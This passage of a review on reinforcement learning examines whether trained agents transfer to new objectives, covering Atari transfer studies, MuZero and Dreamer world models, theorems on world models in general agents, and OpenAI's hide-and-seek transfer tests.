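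The results depended mostly on the new game. Transferred layers made almost no difference on Berzerk, even when they came from a Berzerk agent. On Krull they generally sped up learning and raised final scores, and on River Raid they were mostly harmful. One network had four frozen layers from a good River Raid agent and had to learn only a new output layer to play River Raid again. It never found a useful policy, although output weights that would have restored the original play existed. Further training can therefore fail even when a network already contains what the task requires.

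Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, moved agents between ten Atari games, using two algorithms related to the original. For each transfer, they replaced the output layer with a random one and then trained the whole network. They scored the result by comparing the area under its learning curve with that of a network trained from scratch, so 0 means the areas were equal and −0.5 means the transferred network had half the area. With one algorithm, 28 of the 90 pairs of games had a positive score, while with the other, most scores were close to zero.

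Similarity between games was a poor predictor of transfer. Ms. Pacman and Bank Heist both take place in mazes, but a network trained on Ms. Pacman scored −0.985 on Bank Heist. A network trained on Pong scored 0.725 on Fishing Derby, which looks nothing like Pong. Training first on any of the source games improved results on Fishing Derby under the same algorithm, which suggests that the gain had little to do with what the network learned from the earlier game.

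To find out why transfer was so poor, Sabatelli and Geurts turned to Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. They made versions with a smaller paddle, a noisy picture and a mirrored picture. By their measure, no transfer between the versions improved on training from scratch. They then transferred each network to the same version it had already mastered, again with a random output layer. When they trained only the output layer, the agents recovered their skill almost immediately. When they trained the whole network, the agents finished below the level of networks trained from scratch, and in the noisy version they caught only about 80% of the balls.

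Sabatelli and Geurts think the layers that read the screen and the layer that assigns values have to develop together. A random output layer produces large errors, and training passes these errors back into layers that were working well and bases its next targets on the same bad values. This explanation fits the Catch results, but it does not explain why River Raid networks failed even when their trained layers were frozen.

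The explanation also suggests that it may be hard to choose which layers to keep when the objective changes. The output layer is the obvious one to discard, since it contains the old values most directly. In Hex, resetting the last convolutional layers before training made little difference overall, but discarding the later layers seems riskier in deep Q-networks. When Farebrother and colleagues reused only the convolutional layers for the busy version of Freeway, the agent scored 0.7, compared with 25.4 when they reused the whole network. Reusing the whole network worked better in most of their tests, though one version of HERO was a clear exception.

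### Seventy-two versions of three games

Rusu and colleagues kept all the layers and tested all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. Three of these are the basic games, which left 69 targets for transfer. Their agent was a variant of Rainbow that predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average.

With frozen weights, the basic agents scored anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice as much as the specialists, which were trained from scratch on each version for 200 million steps. In Freeway, one switch sends a chicken hit by a car all the way back to the kerb instead of back one lane. The basic agent still scored 99.9% as much as the specialist, presumably because it already avoided most cars. However, one step up in traffic density reduced its score to 1.4% of the specialist's. In Space Invaders, the basic agent's scores ranged from 1.4% to 55.3%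 of the specialists'.

Changes also interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. Widening the player's cannon in Space Invaders reduced the basic agent to 5.5% of the specialist's score. Adding moving shields as well raised it to 10.9%, even though moving shields alone also hurt the agent. An agent trained on some other version of the game often transferred better than the basic agent, but finding out which one requires trying them on the new game.

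Fine-tuning for 10 million steps worked much better. The fine-tuned agent beat a fresh network trained for the same 10 million steps in 67 of the 69 versions, and in 15 it also beat the specialist. In Freeway with denser traffic, the agent scored 0.37 with frozen weights and 23.55 after fine-tuning, while the fresh network scored 5.94. As with the Hex network, a policy that was useless on the new task was still a good starting point for learning it. The two exceptions were a version of Breakout, described below, and a version of Freeway with heavier traffic and the harsher penalty, where the fine-tuned agent scored 0.00 and the fresh network 0.74.

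Some of these gains may not be due to transfer. Rusu and colleagues also fine-tuned the basic Space Invaders agent on the basic game itself, and its score rose from 2,168 to 33,090. There was no new task to adapt to, so the extra training or the different fine-tuning settings must have removed something that had limited the agent's score. Something similar could have inflated the scores on other versions of Space Invaders.

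### Timed Breakout

The most relevant case for new objectives is Timed Breakout. In ordinary Breakout, the player has five balls to destroy two walls. In the timed game, the player must destroy one wall as fast as possible, using as many of the five balls as needed. The paddle, ball and bricks behave the same way in both games, but the timed game displays the time in seconds instead of the score. It has eight versions. The player can choose the standard game or one with a steerable ball, a catchable ball or invisible bricks, and can play each with a normal or narrower paddle.

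| Version of Timed Breakout | Specialist, 200 million steps | Fresh network, 10 million steps | Basic agent, frozen | Basic agent, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.9 | 82.4 | 116.9 | 112.0 |
| Steerable ball | 55.5 | 71.0 | 106.8 | 101.3 |
| Catch | 255.4 | 72.8 | 253.5 | 320.4 |
| Invisible bricks | 82.4 | 75.7 | 50.2 | 90.1 |
| Narrow paddle, plain | 55.5 | 76.0 | 62.9 | 81.7 |
| Narrow paddle, steerable ball | 51.4 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 80.5 |
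| Narrow paddle, catch | 188.1 | 92.2 | 110.4 | 434.0 |
| Narrow paddle, invisible bricks | 63.2 | 74.8 | 35.3 | 67.7 |

In four of the eight versions, the basic agent beat the specialist without any training on the timed game. There are two reasons to doubt that this shows the agent can take on a new objective immediately.

The specialists were weak, which made them easy to beat. In five of the eight versions, a fresh network with a twentieth of the training also beat the specialist. The specialists' low scores surprised Rusu and colleagues, because the same amount of training had produced far better results on ordinary Breakout.

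The other reason is that the agent's objective hardly changed. Players score points by knocking out bricks under both rules, and the agent's reward comes from those points. The agent also had a reason to hurry in ordinary Breakout. It chose about 15 actions per second, and with γ at 0.99, a brick knocked out one second later counted for only 0.86 of its value. The basic agent had already been training for something close to "as fast as possible", which a human player would regard as a new goal. Timed Breakout therefore resembles making lines of six after training on lines of five. A rule that rewarded the player for preserving the wall would be a much harder test.

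### Simplified games and shortcuts

The extra modes on Atari cartridges are mostly harder than the basic game, so a lower score does not necessarily mean an agent has learned the wrong thing. Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made the games easier instead. They used HackAtari, which modifies a game by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. They tested agents on 17 games, with one to four changes per game.

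The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, and played 30 episodes of each variation with their weights frozen. People who also played the games had little trouble with the easier versions, but the agents lost much of their score. The losses occurred across several learning algorithms and network types, not only in the original deep Q-network.

Delfosse and colleagues attribute the losses to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer during training. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can score well by responding to the paddle and paying little attention to the ball. If the opponent stops moving, the game becomes easier for a person, but the agent loses its cue and misses the ball.

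Nothing in the training discourages an agent from following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The loss depends only on how well the network predicts future reward, and while the paddle and the ball move together, the network can use either one to predict it. Such a shortcut can also affect how well an agent takes on a new objective. If a new reward in Pong rewarded the player for hitting the ball at a particular angle, an agent that already tracked the ball could build on that skill, but one that followed the opponent's paddle would first have to learn about the ball.

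The comparison with people is limited because people already knew how balls and obstacles behave, and they could learn from their mistakes during the test, which the frozen networks could not do. The comparison shows that the agents' skill is narrower than their scores suggest, but not that they would be slow to adjust with more training.

The problem was still open in late 2026. *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces a faster and more easily modified set of Atari games, describes generalisation as a central challenge and notes that agents with high scores can fail after small changes. One possible remedy is to give the agent a set of objects on the screen instead of pixels. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such agents on 13 Atari games and tests them on HackAtari variations.

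### Changing only the reward

Researchers can change the reward in an Atari game and leave everything else alone. *HackAtari* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, gives the example of Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs through the trees to rescue her joey. The game also awards points for punching monkeys, and an agent can earn more from this than from the rescue. Reducing the reward for punching and raising it for reaching the joey leads to a different policy, closer to the game's intended goal.

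This shows that the reward determines what an agent learns, but it does not show whether an agent that has learned to punch is any better at learning to rescue than an untrained one. The punching agent would keep punching if its weights were frozen, so to test this, researchers would have to train it and a fresh network under the new reward for the same number of steps. The transfer studies from 2018 to 2022 do not make this comparison for any full Atari game. Timed Breakout comes closest, but its display also changes.

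Sabatelli and Geurts ran a similar experiment with Catch. In one version, the agent receives a reward only after catching five balls in a row, while the ball and paddle behave as before. A network trained from scratch on this version did not improve at all, probably because it almost never received a reward. A network that had already trained on ordinary Catch did learn, and this was the only version of Catch where training on another version first clearly helped. However, a policy that catches every ball is perfect under both rewards, so the agent only needed to extend its old skill, not use it for something else.

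*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a Pong agent that receives a desired total reward as an input and tries to finish close to it, rather than as high as possible. The same network must therefore pursue different objectives while the picture, opponent and rules stay the same. Each game lasts 25 seconds, and with a discount factor (γ) of 0.997, a point at the very end counts for only about 0.32, so the agent can influence its total through the timing of points as well as their number. The trained agent succeeded with some targets but failed when the target was 4, and the paper attributes both results to the way it was trained. The agent had practised with targets as an input from the beginning, so it was trained to be flexible. An ordinary Pong agent has no such input and would have to learn from new rewards that it should no longer try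 to win by as much as possible.

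## MuZero and world models shaped by one reward

An agent that plans with a world model ought to be easier to redirect than an Atari network that turns pixels straight into actions, because an engineer could replace the reward function and let the agent plan again, as in the corridor. MuZero is the best-known test of this idea. It learns its own model and matches AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules. However, the model is of limited use for a new objective, because it is trained by the same reward as the policy and learns only from the agent's own play.

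### How MuZero learns its model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions. The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last few screens of an Atari game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, like AlphaZero's two heads. With k counting the imagined steps, this gives

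s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Before each move, MuZero runs a tree search like AlphaZero's, but it uses g instead of the rules of the game to move down the tree.

In training, the algorithm takes a stretch of real play and passes the real actions through g for K steps (five in the original work). At each step it compares the model's three predictions with their targets. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is

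Σ [ ℓ(u, r) + ℓ(z, v) + ℓ(π, p) ]

where the sum runs over the steps and each ℓ measures an error. The target for the predicted reward r is the real reward, u. The targets z and π are the same as AlphaZero's, except that in Atari z is the sum of the next few discounted rewards and the search's estimate of the rest.

MuZero's loss has no term that compares a prediction with the next observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", and they consider this a strength. The network can ignore scenery that has no effect on the score. MuZero set a new record across 57 Atari games.

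MuZero's design makes it hard to install a new reward. In the corridor, the reward function took a cell number as its input. In MuZero, g predicts the reward, and no part of the hidden state is labelled as the position of a ball or a paddle, so an engineer would have to train a new reward output on examples. The policy and value outputs would also need retraining because they guide the search, and the Hex networks showed that wrong values can make a search fail even when it has the correct rules.

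MuZero also relies less on planning in Atari than its design suggests. Its scores stopped improving at about 100 search iterations per move, and it played well with only one, when the policy network alone chooses the action. Much of its skill therefore comes from what the policy network learned in training rather than from search during play.

### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a theory of models like MuZero's. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the Bellman update is

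T v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

where the average is over the actions that π may choose and the states that may follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only these policies and functions will reach the same conclusions with either model.

Suppose the corridor has a lamp, and the agent has a third action that switches it on or off. Reward A still gives 1 for reaching cell 5. The lamp never affects this reward, so a model that tracks only the agent's cell correctly predicts the reward of any sequence of actions. Now suppose the agent is instead rewarded for having the lamp on. For any given cell, the model's hidden state is the same whether the lamp is on or off, so no new reward output could distinguish the two cases. A model of the full dynamics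 has to predict both the lamp and the cell, so it could support either reward.

A model can also include every feature but have the wrong transitions. Suppose the reward is instead 1 for reaching the middle cell, and the two end cells no longer end the episode. Cells 1 and 5 are both two steps from the reward, so each has a value of 0.9. If a model wrongly predicts that stepping left from cell 2 leads to cell 5, it still gives that step the correct value, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The error becomes harmful when the reward moves to cell 1, because the agent could reach it from cell 2 in one step, but the model predicts that this step leads to the other end of the corridor.

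Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the class of value-equivalent models until only the true model is left. A single reward and a narrow range of policies leave much more room for error. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, stresses that this freedom is useful because a model can ignore whatever is unrelated to the task.

In theory, a model can discard the lamp, but a large network might still retain information about it by accident, so experiments are needed to determine what MuZero's model contains.

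### Predictions about unfamiliar behaviour

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, compared MuZero's model with the real environment. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout. For a given situation and sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward that the model predicted with what those actions earned in the environment.

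The predictions were very accurate over short sequences, but the errors grew with length, even for the agent's own behaviour. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the policies the same agents learned later. This was less evident in Breakout, possibly because the test extended only five steps ahead.

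To see how much the errors matter for planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates in the search with the results of random play inside the model. In some runs they also gave every action the same prior probability instead of using the policy head. Without the policy head, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with a perfect model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

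With the policy head restored and enough search, planning did better than the policy head alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The policy head helps partly by keeping the search among actions whose outcomes the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model made smaller errors on paths searched with the policy head than on those searched without it.

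All these tests used the old reward, so they are only indirect evidence about new objectives. They show that the model evaluates new behaviour poorly, and most new objectives require new behaviour. If the model mispredicts the reward it was trained on, its hidden states are unlikely to support accurate predictions of a different one. The problem should be smaller for an objective like Timed Breakout, which calls for almost the same behaviour as the old one. With an objective like Misère Hex, the old policy head would direct the search towards bad moves, but removing it would send the search to positions where the model is least accurate.

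The experiments also do not show that MuZero's loss causes the problem. The training data could be the cause, because an agent seldom takes actions it considers bad, so any model that learns from its play will have few examples of them. The remedy for the loss is to make the model predict more about its observations, but if the data are the cause, the agent needs more varied experience.

### New levels and new tasks

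Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tried the first remedy in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They began with Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels while the objective stays the same. After training on 500 levels of each game, MuZero averaged a normalised score of 0.50 on new levels, compared with 0.36 for a Q-learning agent with a similar network but no planning.

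Anand and colleagues then added terms to MuZero's loss. When the model also had to reconstruct the image, the score on new levels rose to 0.57. When it had to predict its own future representations of the screen, the score rose to 0.64.

To see what the original loss had left out, they also trained a separate decoder to redraw the screen from MuZero's hidden states, without letting the decoder influence those states. In the game Chaser, the hidden state contained the precise position of the player's character at the current step, but not at later imagined steps. A model trained with the reconstruction term could predict the position several steps ahead. The character's position matters for the score, so the original loss had failed to preserve information needed even for the old objective.

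For new tasks, Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. MuZero succeeded every time when the task was a familiar one, such as pushing an object, and only the goal position was new. It had much more trouble with tasks it had not trained on:

| Agent | Number of training tasks | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks | Success on new tasks after fine-tuning |
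|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 10 | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 10 | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| Q-learning | 10 | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| MuZero | 45 | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 45 | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |
| Q-learning | 45 | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |

Over 10 million frames of fine-tuning, pretrained agents learned faster than agents that started from scratch, but Anand and colleagues describe the transfer as weak. The pretrained agents had trained on 10 or 45 reward functions, so an agent trained on only one would probably have found the new tasks even harder.

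The agent scored low before fine-tuning partly because it was not given the new reward function. It had to infer the task from its last 15 observations and the rewards it had received, and even during fine-tuning it had to discover by trial and error what earned a reward. Anand and colleagues suggest that this exploration, rather than the model, could be the main obstacle. They also suspect that the training data were too narrow and the memory too short, and that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks because they favour features that mattered in the old ones.

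Image reconstruction made almost no difference to success on new tasks before fine-tuning, and it did not make fine-tuning more efficient overall, so missing visual detail was probably not the main problem.

### Models trained on more varied experience

In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues tried the second remedy, giving their agents the new reward functions directly. They used Dreamer, an agent whose model predicts hidden states and rewards and must also reconstruct the camera image. The model therefore cannot leave out a visible lamp without increasing its loss. Like Dyna, Dreamer trains its policy on imagined experience.

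Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then gave it three new objectives: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. If v is the forward speed in metres per second, the reward for running backward is

r = max(0, min(−v / 10, 1))

so it rises steadily with backward speed up to a maximum of 1. The body, the physics and the camera stayed the same, which makes this a clean change of reward. For each objective, they labelled the stored experience with the new rewards, trained a new reward predictor on it, and trained a new policy inside the world model. They call this zero-shot because the agent has no further contact with the environment, but unlike a test with frozen weights, it involves a good deal of training.

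Dreamer failed at all three new objectives, including running backward, and did about as badly as an agent whose data came from random actions. A second agent, Plan2Explore, did well at all three and also learned to run forward. It had the same kind of world model but had gathered its experience without any task reward. While exploring, it trained five small networks to predict features of the next image, and it earned more reward the more their predictions differed:

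exploration reward = variance of the five predictions

The networks' predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and converge as they train on more examples, so the agent always has an incentive to find something new. It doesn't keep seeking out random events for long, because with enough examples all five networks predict the same average.

Both agents had to reconstruct the image, so the main reason for Dreamer's failure was probably its data. A cheetah that runs forward well has little experience of anything else, so a policy that learns to run backward in Dreamer's imagination depends on predictions learned from few examples. But the forward-running reward had also shaped Dreamer's hidden states, so the experiment does not completely separate the two causes.

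This generality usually reduces performance on individual tasks. Across 20 control tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 564 without practising any of them, while Dreamer averaged 695 when it trained from scratch with each task's reward. An agent trained on data from random actions averaged 342. Plan2Explore scored higher than Dreamer at making a one-legged hopper hop (433 against 337), but much lower at making a four-legged robot walk (183 against 921). Exploring for novelty may not give an agent enough experience of the movements that a later task requires.

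### Connecting a new reward to the model

Plan2Explore still has to learn a predictor for each new reward, because its hidden states have no labels. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, avoid this step by making the model estimate named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, and computing the reward from these alone. In a grid with a goal at column X and row Y, the predicted reward is

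P(column = X) × P(row = Y)

If the model puts the agent in column X with probability 0.9 and in row Y with probability 0.8, the predicted reward is 0.72. An engineer can change the objective by entering different coordinates. The rest of the hidden state contains whatever else the agent needs for control, such as the direction it is facing.

Tamassia and colleagues trained agents to reach one goal, then moved the goal to the opposite room. They did this in two sizes of a flat four-room maze and two sizes of a three-dimensional one. In a fifth test, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, they changed where the agent had to push boxes. They compared their design with DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, giving it a new policy and a new reward predictor trained on relabelled experience. DreamerV3 failed all five tests. Training its world model further helped only in the smaller flat maze.

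DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in the larger flat maze or in Sokoban, so its failures there are weak evidence about transfer. The three-dimensional mazes are more informative, because it had learned the original task there and still could not adapt.

The new design adapted almost immediately in all five tests when it was trained with correct labels for the properties of every state. A version trained without labels had to learn a new reward predictor from relabelled experience, as DreamerV3 did, but it still adapted in four of the five. The model's structure therefore seems to help even when nobody specifies what its properties mean.

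In a separate test, Tamassia and colleagues replaced the reward and used tree search with no further training. The fully labelled models succeeded in 75.6% of cases, compared with 79.3% for the same search with a perfect simulator. The limits of the search therefore account for most of the failures, such as those from the most distant starting points in the larger three-dimensional maze, where the learned models never succeeded.

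This is close to the original hope for a planner, and it comes from models trained on a single task. But the designers had to decide in advance which properties future rewards would depend on. If the corridor model had a labelled output only for the agent's cell, an engineer could move the goal to any cell but could not specify a reward for the lamp, even if the hidden state contained information about the lamp.

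### Competence at many goals

A high score is not good evidence that an agent's model is accurate. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tests three kinds of world model on control tasks, using measures of accuracy that do not depend on reward. Agents could earn high rewards even when their models' hidden dynamics did not match the environment, particularly when they learned from pixels.

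Competence at many goals is much stronger evidence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent with enough of it must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if its design has no separate component for one. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other state. The agent is goal-conditioned, and each goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. For each goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then contains enough information to estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

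√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an optimal agent, δ is 0. If P is also 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two ways to succeed. Suppose an action sometimes opens a door, and the agent will try it ten times. The agent must commit to opening the door either at most r times or more than r times. A competent agent chooses the likelier option, which is "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. If the agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches 7, the action opens the door with a probability of about 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model.

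The theorem shows that the information is in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if its goals concern only the next step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that cannot observe everything.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent with one goal, because the proof depends on varying the goal and observing how the agent's choices change. Such an agent may or may not have an accurate model. For example, it could play Breakout very well but have learned little about how the ball moves in situations it always avoids.

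A single objective can sometimes reveal a whole environment if the agent's values are available as well as its choices. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) use known values and rewards to solve the Bellman equation for the unknown transitions. In the corridor table for reward A, stepping left from cell 3 is worth 0.729, which is 0.9 × 0.81. Cell 2 is the only cell whose best action is worth 0.81, so the step must lead there. The same reasoning recovers every other step in the corridor, but it fails when the reward is in the middle cell, because cells 1 and 5 then have the same value.

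Letcher and colleagues prove that one reward is generally enough to recover a model of a finite environment without chance, provided that no two states happen to have the same value. When chance is involved, the number of rewards generally has to match the number of states, though fewer can be enough in practice. Their method recovered almost perfect models of a four-room maze from agents trained on one goal when there was no chance, four goals when wind sometimes moved the agent, and 20 goals when the agent could be teleported.

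They also trained an agent to move a jointed arm to four target positions, and extracted a model from its values. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at objectives of a different kind, such as reaching a particular joint speed. The original agent's values therefore contained enough information for objectives it had never pursued. Using that information required a separate algorithm, access to the agent's values and reward functions, and training a new policy. With its weights frozen, the agent itself could still pursue only the kind of goal it had trained on.

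## Hide-and-seek agents tested on other tasks

A trained agent might carry over practical skills to a new objective, as well as knowledge of its environment. For example, being able to fetch a box and put it where it is needed is useful for many objectives. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents that had such skills, then tested whether the skills were useful outside the hide-and-seek game where the agents had learned them.

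### One reward and six strategies

The agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with walls, boxes and ramps. Each team has one to three agents, which can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. For the first 40% of each episode the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider receives a reward of 1 at every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, according to OpenAI's *emergent tool use*. The seekers receive the opposite. The only other incentive is a penalty for straying too far from the play area.

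One network controls all the agents, although each acts on its own observations and memory. The network takes in the positions and speeds of the agents and objects in view instead of a picture. Training starts from random weights and uses self-play and proximal policy optimisation, a policy-based algorithm.

At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together or blocking doorways. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and climb in. The hiders responded by locking the ramps out of reach during the preparation phase. At around 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and move it while standing on it, which let them "surf" to the shelter. The hiders then began locking every box before they built anything.

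Each of these strategies became useful because of what the other team had learned, and none earned a reward directly. With the standard settings, the agents needed 132 million episodes before they began locking away the ramps. In OpenAI's runs with much smaller training batches, they never reached this stage in the episodes available.

### The five tests

A hider that builds a good shelter might have learned to choose a place for a box and, as a separate skill, to move a box to any chosen place. A new objective would then require only new choices of place. Alternatively, the network might map the whole situation, including the walls, the seekers and the time left, directly to movements, with no reusable ability to move a box to an arbitrary spot. Both networks could earn the same reward in hide-and-seek, so watching them play would not show which one the training had produced.

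Baker and colleagues therefore designed five tests with the same physics, actions and format of observations as the game:

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind a wall, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than pretraining on exploration |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparisons |
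| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that the agent must discover, using ramps to get between rooms without doors | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Construction from blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder from three long boxes and five cubes | Same final reward as a fresh network, reached slightly more slowly |

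Object counting is a prediction task in which the agent cannot move and is trained on the correct answers instead of a reward. Unlike Misère Hex, which changes only the reward, the other four tasks give the agent a new objective but also remove the opponents and rearrange the rooms.

For each test, Baker and colleagues kept most of the trained network, including its memory, and replaced the final layer of both the policy and the value function with random weights. They then fine-tuned the whole agent on the test. They did not report how the agents performed on the new tasks with their weights frozen.

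The researchers compared the hide-and-seek agents with a network trained from scratch and with one first trained on count-based exploration, a form of intrinsic motivation that rewards an agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. In the usual version of this method, the reward for a state is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits so far, so the reward is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. The second comparison is valuable because any agent that spends a long time among boxes and walls may learn to perceive them and move around them. If exploration helped as much as hide-and-seek, the strategies learned in hide-and-seek would have added nothing.

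Pretraining on hide-and-seek gave faster learning and a higher final reward than either alternative in three of the five tests, but the advantages were small. OpenAI wrote that it "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time." The results are averages over three training runs per test, or six for the blueprint task, where the runs varied more. With so few runs, a slight lead in one test could easily be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out the earlier training, which took hundreds of millions of episodes, so even the gains are evidence of only weak transfer.

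The shelter result is the most surprising. Of the five tests, building a shelter most resembles what the hiders did in training, yet they learned it slightly more slowly than a network trained from scratch.

### Are the skills entangled?

OpenAI attributes the mixed results to skills that are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". Baker and colleagues conjecture that the agents succeeded on three tests by reusing what they had learned about perceiving and remembering their surroundings, and that doing better on the others would have required them to reuse skills.

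Baker and colleagues also took copies of the network from each phase of hide-and-seek and fine-tuned them on the same five tests. Copies from later phases did better on the two tests that involve navigation and memory, but performance on the two construction tests had no clear relation to the phase. This gives some support to the view that the hiders' building skill was not available for reuse. If it had been, copies from after the discovery of shelters should have done better on the construction tests than copies from before it.

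The blueprint task fits the conjecture less well. Moving boxes to specified places looks like a skill, and hide-and-seek pretraining helped with it. Perhaps the agents benefited from already being able to recognise and approach boxes, and learned precise placement anew. The lack of any improvement across the phases makes it hard to attribute the benefit to the hiders' building strategies.

Unfamiliar observations probably also slowed the agents somewhat. The network had trained with opponents, which the tests lacked, and both construction tests included something absent from hide-and-seek, marked sites in one and a cylinder in the other. But this mismatch doesn't explain the pattern of results, because the opponents were missing from all five tests and the agents still did better than fresh networks on three of them, including the one with marked sites.

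The agents may also have had too little fine-tuning, which would fit OpenAI's statement that they could not use their building skill in other contexts "when trained with a low number of samples". More training might well have improved some of the scores. But it could not have made the shelter result a success for transfer, because pretraining saved no time in that test and a network without it reached the same final reward.

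The fresh network's success raises the question of whether the shelter test was too easy. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward depended only on whether a seeker could see them, so they had to discover that a shelter was worth building. The test rewards the shelter itself. Much of what the hiders learned over 25 million episodes may have been the idea of building, which the test supplies through its reward. The old skill would then have less to contribute, although this would not explain the slower learning.

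The random final layer is a more serious alternative to entanglement as an explanation. That layer converts the network's internal activity into movements, so replacing it makes the agent move more or less at random at first, however well the remaining layers encode how to build. Its early experience on the new task then resembles a beginner's. As in Sabatelli and Geurts's experiments with Catch, training from such a start could have damaged useful skills before the agents could use them.

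Replacing the final layer cannot easily explain the differences between the two kinds of pretraining, because the networks pretrained on exploration had theirs replaced too. It could explain why neither kind gave a large advantage over training from scratch. To distinguish entangled skills from skills disrupted by the replacement, Baker and colleagues would have needed to fine-tune the whole network with its old final layer in place as well. The results from Atari and Hex are too mixed to predict the outcome of that test.

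Loss of plasticity seems less likely, because copies of the network from late in training adapted better on the navigation tests than early ones. If long training had made the network harder to change, the late copies should have adapted worse.

Another, simpler difficulty is that the shelter test requires different movements from hide-and-seek. A hider builds around itself, usually from the inside, and often by closing a gap in existing walls. To enclose a cylinder in the open, an agent has to work from the outside and move around it, so the familiar movements would put the boxes in the wrong places. A person who understood what a shelter was for could adjust, but an agent that had learned a particular sequence of movements would have to unlearn some of it. This is close to what OpenAI means by entanglement, and it would explain the slight delay.

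Entanglement is therefore a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not establish it. Baker and colleagues inferred it from the agents' test results and did not examine the network for separate representations, such as one of where a box should go. OpenAI expected more general skills to emerge once agents had to use them in more varied environments. Wong, Porcel and colleagues later trained agents on far more varied tasks in XLand.

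### The same game with a pretrained agent

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also uses hide-and-seek, but its agents run on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had learned from vast amounts of data before it played. The agents improve by writing notes and are not trained on a reward from the game.

The game has one hider and one seeker. The hider arranges the scene, and then the seeker takes its turn. Each player sees the world through first-person images that a video model generates from the simulator's geometry, and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each player reviews its programs and what it saw, works out what went wrong, and adds lessons to a "playbook", a collection of short text files that may also contain code. The playbooks start empty, and the players receive the accumulated lessons in the next round.

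By round 4 (at most 20 games), the hiders were using panels to build a shelter, and by round 10 (at most 50 games), the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls. In the original study, these behaviors took about 25 million and 100 million episodes. In one game a seeker's first leap from the ramp fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

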